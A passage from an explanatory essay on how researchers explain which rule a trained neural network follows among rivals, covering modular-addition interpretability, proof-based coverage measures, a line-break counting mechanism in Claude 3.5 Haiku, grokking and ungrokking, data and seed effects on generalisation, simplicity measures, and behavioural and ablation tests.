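| 7 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 8 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 15 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 23 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

The row for 15 shows why one frequency would not be enough. At *k* = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 gets a cosine of 0.998, almost the same as the correct answer. The other frequencies separate the two, and with equal constants, no wrong answer scores more than 2.59.

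Several kinds of evidence support this account. Only six frequencies are significant in the first set of weights, and the later parts of the network use five of them. The sum of cosines accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's scores across all pairs and answers. Ten directions in the network's activity, one for the sine and one for the cosine at each frequency, carry nearly everything that reaches the output. When Nanda and colleagues kept only these ten directions, the loss halved. When they removed only these ten, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from treating all 113 answers as equally likely. Erasing any one of the five frequencies from the final scores seriously hurt performance, while erasing everything except the five improved it, reducing the loss by 70%.

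A lookup table that stores the training answers fits the training data perfectly but does not determine the answers to the other 8,939 pairs. Each of those pairs could have any of 113 answers, so the number of rules that fit the training data is 113 to the power 8,939, which has more than 18,000 digits. The cosine formula rules out nearly all of them at once, without anyone having to think of them in advance. For example, a rule that adds correctly except that it answers 0 to 50 + 50 would fit the training data if that pair was not included. But the formula depends on *a* and *b* only through their sum, so a network that follows it must give 50 + 50 the same answer as 49 + 51.

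The formula leaves 5% of the variance unexplained, and in principle the remainder could change the answer to some pairs. With only 12,769 pairs, Nanda and colleagues could run the network on all of them. But anyone could have learned that the network adds correctly by doing the same, without looking inside it. The study is good evidence that a nearly full description is possible for at least one trained network, but it doesn't show that such a description is necessary to find out which rule a network of this size follows.

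It also does not show that the method would work on harder tasks. Nanda and colleagues write that the analysis took a lot of manual effort. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the work to other mathematical operations, notes that the technique used to find these frequencies, Fourier transforms, is specific to modular addition. The account also fits at least one rather different network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, uses the same trigonometric formulas to add numbers presented as images. Researchers disagree about whether all networks that learn this task use the same algorithm, and *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that researchers have found a different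 one in networks without attention.

### Measuring how much a description covers

A description may sound complete and still miss much of what a network does. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring this by using the description to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy, then looking at how long the proof is and how high the bound is.

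Their networks read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each is a transformer with one attention head and no other layers. The head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to into the output. On average, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. If the input is 30, 30, 30 and 31, then 31 gets 3.4 parts of the attention and each 30 gets one part, which gives 31 slightly more than half.

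Running such a network on all 64⁴ inputs, nearly 17 million, proves how accurate it is without any understanding of how it works, but this proof is very long. Gross and colleagues shorten it by using their description to avoid checking most of the inputs. For instance, they show that if the network is right on certain simple sequences, with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the more varied sequences built from the same numbers. Wherever the description leaves a value open, the proof has to use the value that would lower the accuracy most, so a description that misses something important gives a poor guarantee.

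They tried 102 proof strategies on 151 networks that differed only in seed. Four of the strategies give an idea of the results:

| Proof | What it uses | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing about the network's workings | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | How the network divides into separate paths | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Also the way attention grows with the size of a number | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
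| Sub-cubic, cruder version | The same, with a looser way of adding up the parts | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than the brute-force proof and loses less than five percentage points of accuracy. The even shorter proofs lose much more. The proofs in the last two rows have the same length but very different guarantees. The better one relies on the fact that some parts of the network's computation hardly vary with certain inputs. Gross and colleagues also found that, among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was usually higher for networks that matched the simplified description more closely.

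If a network is guaranteed to be right on at least 95.3% of all possible inputs, it cannot be following a rule that differs from "output the largest number" on more than 4.7% of them. This excludes many rival rules without having to identify them, but rare and disastrous exceptions could still fall within that 4.7%.

A correct description can still get a low guarantee. Gross and colleagues tried simplifying three of the matrices (grids of weights) that determine the head's attention. The actual errors were small, but the researchers could not explain why they didn't add up, so the proof had to assume the worst possible combination, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small errors fail to build up from layer to layer. If so, the method would understate how good our descriptions of larger networks are, perhaps badly. They suggest that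 estimates of what typically happens might replace the worst-case assumptions, though this would give up some of the certainty of a proof. So far the method has worked only on toy networks, and by the researchers' own account the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights.

### Predicting an error in a language model

The case for describing the rule in full would be stronger if the description revealed something that tests of the model's answers had missed. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model from Anthropic. The paper examines how the model decides where to break lines in text with a fixed line width, as in old emails and scanned documents.

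Deciding when to start a new line is harder for a language model than it looks, because the model receives text as a list of tokens, with no indication of how many characters each one contains. In one test passage, lines are at most 50 characters long, and the last line has reached 42 characters with the words "also called". The word "tin" would fit, but "aluminum" followed by a full stop needs ten characters, so if that comes next the model should start a new line. Claude 3.5 Haiku got this right, giving a line break a probability of 0.79.

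Gurnee and colleagues traced the calculation through the model. Attention heads in the first two layers estimate the number of characters since the last line break, roughly by counting tokens, multiplying by an average length of about four characters, and correcting for tokens that are longer or shorter than that. The model estimates the width of the previous line in a similar way. Other heads compare the two estimates and respond when the current line is nearly as long as the previous one. Several of these heads respond at different distances from the end of the line, and together they indicate how many characters remain. Later layers compare this number with the length of the word the model is about to produce.

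To check the account, Gurnee and colleagues left the text alone and changed the model's internal estimate of the character count by replacing activity along six directions. This was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Deleting the same six directions made its predictions much worse where a line break came next, but had little effect elsewhere.

The account also suggested a way to fool the model. The counting heads count from the previous line break, so anything else they treat as a starting point should upset the count. Gurnee and colleagues examined these heads on a wider range of texts and found that some also attend to the symbols `@@`. These symbols appear in git diffs, which list changes to computer code, and there it can make sense to start counting somewhere other than at the line break. They predicted that `@@` would draw the heads' attention away from the line break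 in ordinary prose too, where it has no such meaning.

Gurnee and colleagues inserted `@@` into the passage about aluminum without changing the length of the lines. The heads attended to the symbols as well as to the line break, and the model no longer predicted the line break properly. Odd characters alone don't explain this, because when they tried 180 two-character sequences in the same positions, a line break remained the model's top prediction with most of them. The few that seriously disrupted the prediction were mostly sequences found in code, such as `>>` and `}}`. The more a sequence drew the counting heads' attention away from the line break, the more it tended to disrupt the prediction. `@@` also caused errors when they asked the model directly to compare the lengths of two pieces of text.

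A line containing `@@` is a separating input, in the sense used for the bracket task. It distinguishes the rule "count from the last line break" from a rival rule in which certain other symbols can also affect where the count begins. The two rules agree on ordinary prose, and the rival would have been hard to think of without knowing about the heads. This is the best evidence so far that studying a mechanism can reveal rival rules that nobody had named.

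Gurnee and colleagues' earlier failures support the same point. They first tested for quantities they expected the model to represent, but made little progress because they did not yet know to distinguish the width of the line from the number of characters so far. They got further after they used an automatic method to split the model's activity into many small features and examined which ones mattered. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* followed up the study with openly available models and found similar features for position in a line. It also found that automatically generated labels for these features often miss what they do in the counting mechanism, so finding the features is not enough to explain how the model counts.

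Still, the description that led to the prediction was far from full. Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines, how it allows for uncertainty in its count, or how it handles words made up of several tokens. The mechanism alone did not lead them to `@@`, which they found by searching other texts for unusual behaviour in the heads. They found the other disruptive sequences by trying them out. A partial description, together with some searching, was enough to find one rival, but it does not show that there are no others.

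### How a rule works and why training produced it

Even a perfect description of a network doesn't explain why training produced it. The sum of cosines shows how Nanda and colleagues' network adds, but not why training led to this method when a lookup table would have fitted the training data just as well, or why the network uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt a phrase from the philosophy of science, "explaining why by explaining how". Explaining how a network computes its answers can show why it answered 7 to 100 + 20, but not why training produced that way of computing them. Their definition of mechanistic explanation excludes one leading answer to the question about training. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) argues that a network changes from memorising to adding because the part that adds is more efficient. Ayonrinde and Jaburi class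 this explanation as non-ontic, and therefore not mechanistic, because it relies on a hypothesised measure of efficiency rather than on something that exists in the network, though they don't call it a bad explanation.

Defenders of full description can reply that we need to know what a network has learned before we can ask why it learned it. Nanda and colleagues' study gives this reply some support. Once the researchers knew which five frequencies the finished network used, they could measure how much it had relied on them at earlier stages of training. They removed the five frequencies from the network's scores at each stage and checked how much worse it did on the training pairs. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, the damage grew steadily, although the network's loss on unfamiliar pairs hardly changed. The network was already building its method of addition. Its sudden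 improvement on unfamiliar pairs came later, as the remains of the memorised answers disappeared. Someone who had only the accuracy figures would have looked for the cause of the new rule at the wrong point in training.

But the reply is too strong if it means that we can know nothing about the cause without a description. Nanda and colleagues also found that accuracy on unfamiliar pairs never jumped when they trained their networks without weight decay or some similar pressure towards small weights. They could see this from the networks' answers alone, as McCoy and colleagues could with the effect of the seed on BERT. We can discover that a feature of training makes a difference by changing it and looking at the model's answers. We need a description to know how it makes that difference, for example what weight decay did to the network during the 8,000 passes in which its performance on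 unfamiliar pairs hardly changed.

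## The case for explaining the choice by how training went

On the historical view, a network follows one rule rather than another because of how it was trained, meaning the data, the starting weights, and the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights). The finished network contains the mechanism for the rule it follows, but no record of the rules it might have learned instead. We can't learn from studying a NESTED network whether another seed or more weight decay would have given us EQUAL-COUNT.

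### Judging a network by its past

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop during training, argued for this view in *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient in 2023. Saphra uses "creationism" to mean the habit of analysing only a model's final state, and compares it to an old European belief that a bird was honoured to find a cuckoo's egg in its nest. Without knowing how cuckoos evolved, people could hardly tell that the cuckoo was exploiting its host. A pattern of activity inside a trained network can mislead us in the same way. It may have mattered early in training and since lost its function, like the human tailbone, or it may be a side effect that never had one.

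For example, she and her colleagues sorted fine-tuned BERT models into basins and found that each basin went with a different way of generalising. They couldn't rule out from the finished models alone that those in the worse basin were just slower and would have reached the better one with more training. So they looked at checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Models near the centre of either basin became more closely connected to their neighbours as training went on, so a run could get stuck, although some runs did move to the better basin.

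Saphra adapted a famous line about evolution in Quanta Magazine (2025): "Nothing makes sense in AI except in the light of stochastic gradient descent" (the standard method of adjusting weights step by step). But Neel Nanda, first author of the modular addition study, told the podcast AXRP (2023) that the field's core goal is to understand a single finished network, and that in his own work the story of training "just fell out" of that understanding. Even so, he had to train networks without weight decay to learn that it mattered.

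Saphra would probably accept this last point. She writes that causal claims need interventions, and that some simple claims, such as which inputs a neuron responds to, need no evidence from training history. Checkpoints show what happened in one run, but to find out why the model learned one rule rather than the other, researchers have to change the data, the starting weights or the optimiser and train again.

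In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) hope that researchers will eventually use mathematics to predict the results of such experiments. They propose a "learning mechanics" that would describe how a model moves through the space of possible weights during training, much as physics describes how objects move under forces. Researchers know the equations that govern each step and can record every weight, but training is hard to predict because millions of weights interact. As evidence of progress, Simon and colleagues point to simplified networks whose training they can solve exactly, and to simple laws that relate a model's performance to its size. They expect the theory to relate to interpretability roughly as physics relates to biology.

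This programme does not yet help much to explain why a model follows one rule rather than a rival. It mainly aims to predict coarse statistics such as the loss, and a perfect prediction of the loss would be the same whether the model learned NESTED or EQUAL-COUNT. Simon and colleagues also expect their theory to fail in many small, handcrafted cases, and researchers have studied rival rules most carefully in such cases.

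### When memorising costs more than a general rule

The most developed historical explanation concerns why the network that adds modulo 113 does not simply memorise its training pairs. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, by Vikrant Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, attributes this to how large the weights have to be under each solution. The paper uses "circuit" for a mechanism that does the whole task, from input to answer. One circuit memorises the training pairs and another computes the sum.

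With weight decay, training minimises

loss = (error on the training data) + (α/2) ‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖ is the norm of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) and α sets the strength of the weight decay. Once a circuit gives the correct answer the highest score on every training example, multiplying all its scores by the same number makes it more confident and reduces the error further. But larger scores require larger weights, which weight decay penalises. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large scores with a small norm. Training can lower the loss by strengthening the more efficient circuit and weakening the other.

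Now suppose that a network has learned *D* examples and we add one more. If it already gets the new example right, nothing has to change. If it gets it wrong, it needs extra weight to store the answer. A circuit that adds will be right about every new pair, while a circuit that memorises will be wrong about nearly all of them. Write *P*gen for the norm that the adding circuit needs to reach a given score, and *P*mem(*D*) for the norm that the memorising circuit needs. *P*gen stays the same as the data grow, and *P*mem(*D*) rises. With only a handful of examples, memorising should be cheaper. Somewhere there should then be a critical data size *D*crit at which

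*P*mem(*D*crit) = *P*gen

Training should favour memorising below this size and adding above it. Changing α changes the penalty on both circuits in the same proportion, so it should not move the crossing point.

To explain grokking, the delayed improvement on unfamiliar pairs, Varma and colleagues also assume that the adding circuit takes longer to learn, so the network memorises first and switches later. In a small simulation with two ready-made circuits, the delay appeared only when both assumptions held. Performance on new examples never improved when they made the general circuit less efficient, and it improved at once when they let both circuits develop at the same speed.

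From the critical data size, they derived a prediction that nobody had tested. If a network that already adds perfectly is trained further on fewer than *D*crit of the same pairs, it should gradually stop adding. It already answers all the remaining examples correctly by adding, but memorising them is now more efficient.

Varma and colleagues found this effect and named it "ungrokking". They trained networks on all 12,769 pairs and then on subsets of 390 to 1,494. With small enough subsets, the networks still got every training pair right, but their accuracy on the other pairs fell from high to near zero. The drop was sharp, and it came at almost the same subset size whatever the strength of the weight decay. They also saw ungrokking on other arithmetic tasks, and for most of these the strength of the weight decay again didn't affect the subset size at which it happened.

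They also measured the norms separately. They trained some networks on random answers, which could only be memorised. As the data grew, these networks needed larger weights to reach the same scores, while networks that added needed weights of about the same size throughout. Finally, they trained 200 networks from scratch on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, where the two circuits might be evenly matched. At least six ended with middling accuracy on unfamiliar pairs, apparently using a mixture of both circuits. The theory allowed for this result but didn't require it.

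Ungrokking is strong evidence, because few people would have expected it without the theory. It also shows that this explanation depends less on training history than it first appears to. The networks had learned to add before they saw the small data sets, and they lost the ability anyway. The outcome depended on which circuit was more efficient under the current conditions. Training history still mattered to some extent. A network trained from scratch on about 2,000 pairs reached roughly 70% accuracy on the remaining pairs, while networks that had first learned to add reached the same level with only 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical size is an oversimplification, because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

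A larger gap is that other researchers have seen grokking without weight decay, though it is then slower and often harder to produce. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent has some other tendency with a similar effect, but didn't test this. Later work fits the general picture of competing circuits. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) cites a study by Zhu and colleagues in which grokking occurred only with a large enough training set, and one by Huang and colleagues in which the competition also depended on model size.

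The argument about data size works because memorising fails on new examples of the same kind. NESTED and EQUAL-COUNT both handle such examples correctly, so more bracket strings like those in the training data would not force either circuit to grow. One circuit may still need smaller weights than the other. More data of the same kind won't change which one does, but a different kind might.

### Sentences that decide between two grammars

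Qin and colleagues tested this with small language models that turned statements into questions. Given "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the model should produce "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" Two rules fit this example. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb ("does", "do", "doesn't") to the front, and the hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause. They disagree about "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move":

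- The linear rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"
- The hierarchical rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

The training questions included no sentences of this kind, but the models also had a second task, copying statements unchanged, and those statements could include them. Linguists call these sentences centre-embedded because a clause ("who doesn't sing") interrupts the main clause. In right-branching sentences, such as the one about the dogs, the extra clause comes at the end.

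Qin and colleagues kept the questions the same and changed only the statements that the models were trained to copy, training 50 models with different random seeds on each version of the data. With no copying, or with only right-branching statements, none of the 50 models in either condition learned the hierarchical rule. With only centre-embedded statements, the models strongly favoured it. The models in all three conditions scored 100% on ordinary test questions.

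A copied sentence gives no information about how to form a question, so both rules fitted all the data in every condition. Even so, the centre-embedded sentences determined which rule the models learned. To explain this, Qin and colleagues suggest that a model can predict right-branching sentences by matching each verb to a nearby noun. In centre-embedded sentences, clauses interrupt each other, so the model has to keep track of several subjects and verbs at once, and a tree-like representation does this more efficiently. The model could then use the same representation to form questions. This is plausible, but they inferred it from linguistic theory and the models' answers and did not trace the representation inside the network.

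A second task, in which the models changed past-tense verbs to the present, gave similar results. In "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled", the verb becomes "smiles" if it agrees with the subject and "smile" if it agrees with the nearest noun. When 5% of the training sentences were centre-embedded, most models did worse than chance on right-branching sentences for which the two rules give different answers. As that share rose towards half, most models came to make the verb agree with the subject.

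Mixing the two kinds of statement made the outcome of the question task less predictable. Qin and colleagues measured accuracy every 2,000 steps on questions where the two rules give different answers. In some runs it swung up and down throughout training, even though accuracy on ordinary questions stayed steady. Runs that settled ended near 0% or 100%, meaning the model followed one rule consistently. With certain mixtures, such as 10% right-branching statements, some seeds settled on one rule and some on the other. Asking why a model follows one rule rather than the other only makes sense for runs that settled.

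The variety of the sentences determined whether the models learned a general rule at all. Two sentences can have different words but the same grammatical structure, which linguists draw as a tree. Qin and colleagues kept 50,000 centre-embedded statements in the training data and varied the number of different trees among them:

| Different trees | Typical outcome |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | Stable, but the hierarchical rule works only for familiar structures |
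| 5 to 20 | Unstable |
| 50 or more | Stable, with the hierarchical rule applied generally |

Qin and colleagues found the same pattern with data that favoured the linear rule. Variety in the training data pushed models towards some general rule, and the kind of sentence determined which one. These models had a vocabulary of 72 words, and they warn that larger models trained on many tasks may behave differently.

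### The same data and 278 different seeds

Data cannot explain why two runs on the same data turn out differently. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) studied this question with 278 small transformers that differed only in their starting weights and the order of their data.

The models learned about 5,175 cities identified only by codes. During pretraining they saw the results of seven geometric calculations, for example that the distance between city 6400 and city 8995 is 728. They never saw the coordinates, so they had to work out something like a map from the relations between cities. Fine-tuning then taught them a new task, giving the angle between a line joining two cities and a line joining two others. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. The test combined cities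 from both groups, which the models had seen together in pretraining but not in fine-tuning.

The final pretraining losses of all 278 models were within 5% of each other. After fine-tuning, their accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. A model that always gave the most common angle would score 0.10. Yang and Park counted only scores above 0.205 as real generalisation across the groups, and 216 of the 278 models fell short. Most of these had still learned the fine-tuning task well for cities within one group.

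Small differences in loss don't account for the range. Yang and Park fine-tuned 266 of the runs from checkpoints with almost exactly the same loss, and the scores still ran from 0.08 to 0.45. The pretraining seed mattered much more than the fine-tuning seed, accounting for about 74% of the variation in a random sample of 43 pretrained models, each fine-tuned ten times.

The outcome seems to depend on the combination of starting weights and data order, rather than on either alone. Yang and Park took ten seeds and combined the starting weights of each with the data order of every other. A seed's original score did not predict how well its starting weights did with other data orders, or how well its data order did with other starting weights. However, they trained each combination only once.

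They suspected that the deciding factor was the representation of the cities that each model had formed by the end of pretraining. To test this, they built a version of the set-up in which they added each city's true coordinates to the network's activations, during both pretraining and fine-tuning. Other networks received coordinates that belonged to the wrong cities:

| Coordinates supplied | Accuracy within a group | Accuracy across groups |
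|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 | 0.17 |
| Shuffled among cities | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| True | 0.97 | 0.90 |

Next, they tried to move a good representation from one model to another. They took one of the three best models as a teacher and gave a poor model some further pretraining, during which they pulled its activations in the fifth of six layers towards the teacher's. They kept up the pull during fine-tuning. For comparison, they trained the same poor model to imitate the teacher's answers instead of its activations. They did this with two poor models and with a third whose pretraining had never mentioned cities from both groups together:

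| Treatment | Poor model 1 | Poor model 2 | Model with separated groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.096 | 0.075 | 0.080 |
| Copying the teacher's answers | 0.073 | 0.073 | 0.078 |
| Copying the teacher's representation | 0.280 | 0.271 | 0.320 |

Models with separated groups barely improved when Yang and Park supplied the missing relations after pretraining, and none of the 25 runs scored above 0.205. Copying the representation did work.

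These controls make the experiment a test of a contrastive explanation. Comparing a good model with a poor one leaves too many possible causes, and each control holds some of them fixed. The shuffled coordinates also gave every city its own consistent marker, and the networks given them learned the within-group task nearly as well, so the correct layout explains the jump to 0.90, not the marker or the fit to the data. Copying answers involved the same teacher, text and number of steps as copying the representation, which rules out the extra training as the cause. Yang and Park also pulled the poor models towards their own earlier activations to test whether holding a representation steady was enough, but the models' scores stayed low.

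As in Lipton's account, the explanation is something present in the successful case that has no counterpart in the other. The foil is still vague: it is only "failing to generalise across the groups". Yang and Park did not work out what rule the poor models follow when they get the mixed questions wrong. They also could not say which property of a good representation matters. For instance, whether both groups of cities fitted a single map hardly predicted a model's score.

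The result also complicates the historical view. The poor models gained some of the teacher's ability without sharing its history. To that extent, what matters is the representation left by pretraining, which we can examine in a single checkpoint. But the copied representation raised scores only to about 0.28, while the best models reached at least 0.40 on their own. The benefit also faded or never appeared when Yang and Park stopped the pull before fine-tuning.

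They repeated the test on the 160-million-parameter and 410-million-parameter versions of Pythia, a family of openly available language models. Each version has ten copies pretrained with different seeds. Fine-tuning taught the models which city each of 400 invented people lived in and which country each city was in. It also gave the country directly for 240 of the people, and the test asked for the country of the other 160. The weakest of the smaller models scored 0.222 after ordinary fine-tuning, 0.256 when its activations were pulled towards its own earlier ones, and 0.403 when they were pulled towards a stronger model's. With the larger models, copying activations from layers 20 and 22 (of 24) beat the control in 22 of 24 settings. Copying answers again made little difference.

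The replication is less clean than the original experiment. Yang and Park first tried copying from earlier layers of the larger model with a stronger pull, which did no better than the control. They then moved to deeper layers and a lighter pull. They chose their "strong" models by how well the models learned while their representations were held fairly steady. One of the two strong models at the larger size scored only 0.30 after ordinary fine-tuning, among the lowest of the ten.

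Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, suggest that generalisation in larger models may depend on how easily the relevant facts can be read from a model's activations before fine-tuning. They taught eleven language models arbitrary facts built on familiar ones. For example, they assigned each continent an animal, so a model might learn that Paris goes with "crab" and then have to work out that Munich does too. They did this for 70 relations. Before fine-tuning, they measured how well a simple linear classifier could read the original fact, such as the continent, from the model's activations. In every model, the relations that were easiest to read generalised best, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92. The link remained strong after they allowed for how well the model could recall the original facts. However, they did not change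 the representations, so the study shows that readability predicts generalisation well but does not yet show that it causes it.

### What makes a rule simple?

People often explain why training produced one rule rather than another by saying that training favours simple rules. This explains something only if we can measure simplicity without looking at which rule the network learned. Otherwise, calling that rule simpler may just restate that the network learned it. Varma and colleagues had a separate measure because they measured the norms in networks that only memorised or only added.

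Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, show how hard it is to find a neutral measure. Suppose that a function turns whole numbers from 0 to 18 into whole numbers from 0 to 18, and we know that it turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. What does it do to 0? Two of the many functions that fit are

*f*₁(*x*) = *x*

*f*₂(*x*) = *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11), modulo 19

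*f*₁ gives 0 and *f*₂ gives 9. Most people prefer *f*₁, perhaps because it belongs to a small family, the straight lines *a*₁*x* + *a*₀, which has 361 members. But *f*₂ belongs to a family of the same size, *x*³ − 4*x*² + *a*₁*x* + *a*₀. The cubic family looks contrived because we already think in straight lines. Past success with straight lines doesn't justify the preference either, because generalizing from past problems to the next one is another learning problem in which more than one rule fits the data.

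The usual proposal for a universal measure is the length of the shortest computer program that produces the data. Solomonoff induction, a theory from the 1960s, makes predictions by combining all possible programs and giving more weight to shorter ones. Program length depends on the programming language, and a language with a built-in command for *f*₂ would need only a very short program for that function. Translating between languages adds only a fixed length, so the choice of language matters less as the data grow. But for any fixed amount of data, someone can design a language that yields whatever preference they like.

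Ebtekar and colleagues therefore replace absolute simplicity with what they call accessibility, which depends on the information a learner already has. The full text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone who owns a copy can pick it out with the words "Text of *Hamlet*". Ebtekar and colleagues prove that another method can beat this adjusted version of Solomonoff induction only to the extent that it already contains information about the data to be predicted. No computer can carry out the ideal method, and they offer only preliminary evidence that today's AI systems approximate it. Several philosophers, including Sterkenburg, also dispute that it should be the standard for all inductive reasoning.

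Others think that a preference for some rules succeeds because of the subject matter. In *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, the philosophers Batterman and Woodward (2025) accept that training probably favours functions with a low norm, which tend to be smooth, but argue that this does not explain why such functions classify new images correctly. The explanation must also include the fact that brightness in images usually changes slowly within an object and sharply at its edges. The same preference may lead to failure on data that lack this kind of structure.

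Batterman and Woodward ask why networks generalise well, which is a different question from why training produced a particular rule. A network could learn a rule because the rule is smooth, then generalise badly because the real pattern isn't smooth. Still, the experiments with questions suggest that how rules rank also depends on the data. With the same architecture and training questions, models learned the linear rule after copying one kind of sentence and the hierarchical rule after copying another, so no fixed ranking of the two rules by simplicity predicts both results.

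A defender of the universal measure can answer that we should consider the shortest program for the whole training set, including the copied sentences. If a model needs a tree-like representation to copy centre-embedded sentences, reusing it for questions adds little length. This reply is reasonable and resembles Ebtekar and colleagues' idea of accessibility. It also means we can't say which question rule is simpler until we know what else the model had to learn.

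Even then, simplicity would not explain the differences between seeds. Yang and Park's 278 models had the same architecture and training data, so any measure that depends only on those ranks the possible rules identically for all of them. Such a measure might explain why most of the models failed to generalise across the two groups of cities, but not why a few succeeded.

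## How an explanation of a generalisation choice is tested

Researchers must first establish from a network's answers that it follows NESTED rather than EQUAL-COUNT. They then look inside the network or repeat its training to find out why. A test that shows why a network answers False to `)(` may not show why training produced such a network, or why another run ended differently.

| Test | What researchers do | What it can help to explain | Main control |
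|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Try inputs on which the rules disagree | Nothing yet, but it shows which rule needs explaining | Other rules that fit the same answers |
| Internal | Change the activity inside a trained network | Why this network gives one rule's answer | The same change to random parts, or to a random network |
| Training | Change one thing about training and train again | Why training led to one rule, and sometimes why two runs differ | Repeated runs, and an equally large but irrelevant change |
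| Population | Look for an internal sign that goes with one rule across many runs | Where two runs may differ | Runs with the same settings |
| Forecast | Predict the rule before seeing the answers | Whether an explanation holds for new cases | Predictions that ignore the network's internals |

### Trying inputs on which the rules disagree

Suppose that a network follows either NESTED or EQUAL-COUNT, but departs from its rule on 5% of strings. We try three separating strings, `)(`, `))((` and `)()(`, and it answers False each time. If it follows NESTED, the chance of this is 0.95³, or about 86%. If it follows EQUAL-COUNT, it must have made three mistakes in a row, which has a chance of 0.05³, or one in 8,000. Dividing the first chance by the second gives the likelihood ratio:

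(0.95 / 0.05)³ = 19³ = 6,859

Each further False would multiply the ratio by 19, and each True would divide it by 19. To update our beliefs, we multiply our starting odds of NESTED against EQUAL-COUNT by this ratio, so what we should believe depends on both. Someone who thought EQUAL-COUNT a hundred times as likely as NESTED should now think NESTED about 69 times as likely as EQUAL-COUNT.

Another rule, FIRST-OPEN, requires only equal totals and an opening bracket at the start. All three test strings begin with a closing bracket, so FIRST-OPEN also gives False for each of them. The likelihood ratio between NESTED and FIRST-OPEN is therefore 1, and would still be 1 after a hundred more strings of this kind. Separating the two rules requires a string like `())(()`, which begins with an opening bracket but has a misplaced closing bracket later.

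| Network's answers | NESTED against EQUAL-COUNT | NESTED against FIRST-OPEN |
|---|---|---|
| False to the first three strings | 6,859 | 1 |
| False to `())(()` as well | 130,321 | 19 |
| True to `())(()` instead | 361 | 1/19 |

In the last row, NESTED still fits the answers much better than EQUAL-COUNT, but FIRST-OPEN now fits them better than either. The most common mistake with behavioural tests is to treat a rule's better fit than one rival as proof that the model follows that rule.

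This mistake is easy to make with real networks. Eighteen of the networks that Li and colleagues trained behaved much like FIRST-OPEN. They classified ordinary strings correctly, but on separating strings they answered True if the first bracket was an opening one and False otherwise. The researchers had built their data around two rules, and they found this third one when they grouped the networks by their individual answers to 1,000 separating strings. About 55% of those strings began with a closing bracket, so these networks agreed with NESTED about 55% of the time, and from the total score alone they would have seemed to be guessing.

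The calculation also assumes that a network's mistakes are independent. If the network mishandles every string that begins with a closing bracket, testing three such strings provides little more evidence than testing one. Retesting the same string adds nothing, because the network will give the same answer. A good set of separating inputs therefore varies everything a rival rule might depend on, such as string length and the position of the first misplaced bracket.

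### Disabling part of the network

Once we know that a network answers False to `)(`, we can try to find the parts responsible by ablation, which means disabling parts of the network. *Unboxing the Black Box*, a 2025 survey, describes zero ablation, which sets a part's activity to zero, and mean ablation, which sets it to its average over many inputs. Resampling ablation replaces the part's activity with the activity it had on some other input.

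Suppose a component outputs 4 when it finds a misplaced bracket and 10 when it does not. Zero ablation sets its output to 0, and mean ablation might set it to 7. Later layers have never received either number from this component, so they may behave oddly for reasons unrelated to brackets. Resampling gives them a 4 or a 10 that does not depend on the current string. *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues for resampling on these grounds. Researchers usually want to know whether a component carries information that matters, not how the network would perform without it.

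Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, shows how badly a test can go wrong even in a simple case. The model was the small version of GPT-2, which has 144 attention heads. Given four words, a full stop and the first three words again, it had to produce the fourth. Huang began with existing code meant to disable one head at a time. The code acted after the model had mixed the heads' outputs, so it removed a little of each head's output in the layer. Its results had almost no correlation (0.057) with those of a corrected version, and the two versions' lists of the five most important heads had none in common.

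Accuracy was also a poor measure. The model got 99.5% of the copying examples right, so disabling a head could make it much less confident without changing many answers. On a comparison task in arithmetic, the model got every answer wrong, so no ablation could lower its score. Huang measured the probability of the correct answer instead.

Huang then picked the five most important heads using half of the copying examples and tested them on the other half. Disabling one of these heads typically cut the probability of the right word by about a third, compared with about 3% for randomly chosen heads and about 5% for other heads in the same layers. None of 1,000 random sets of either kind had as large an effect as the chosen five.

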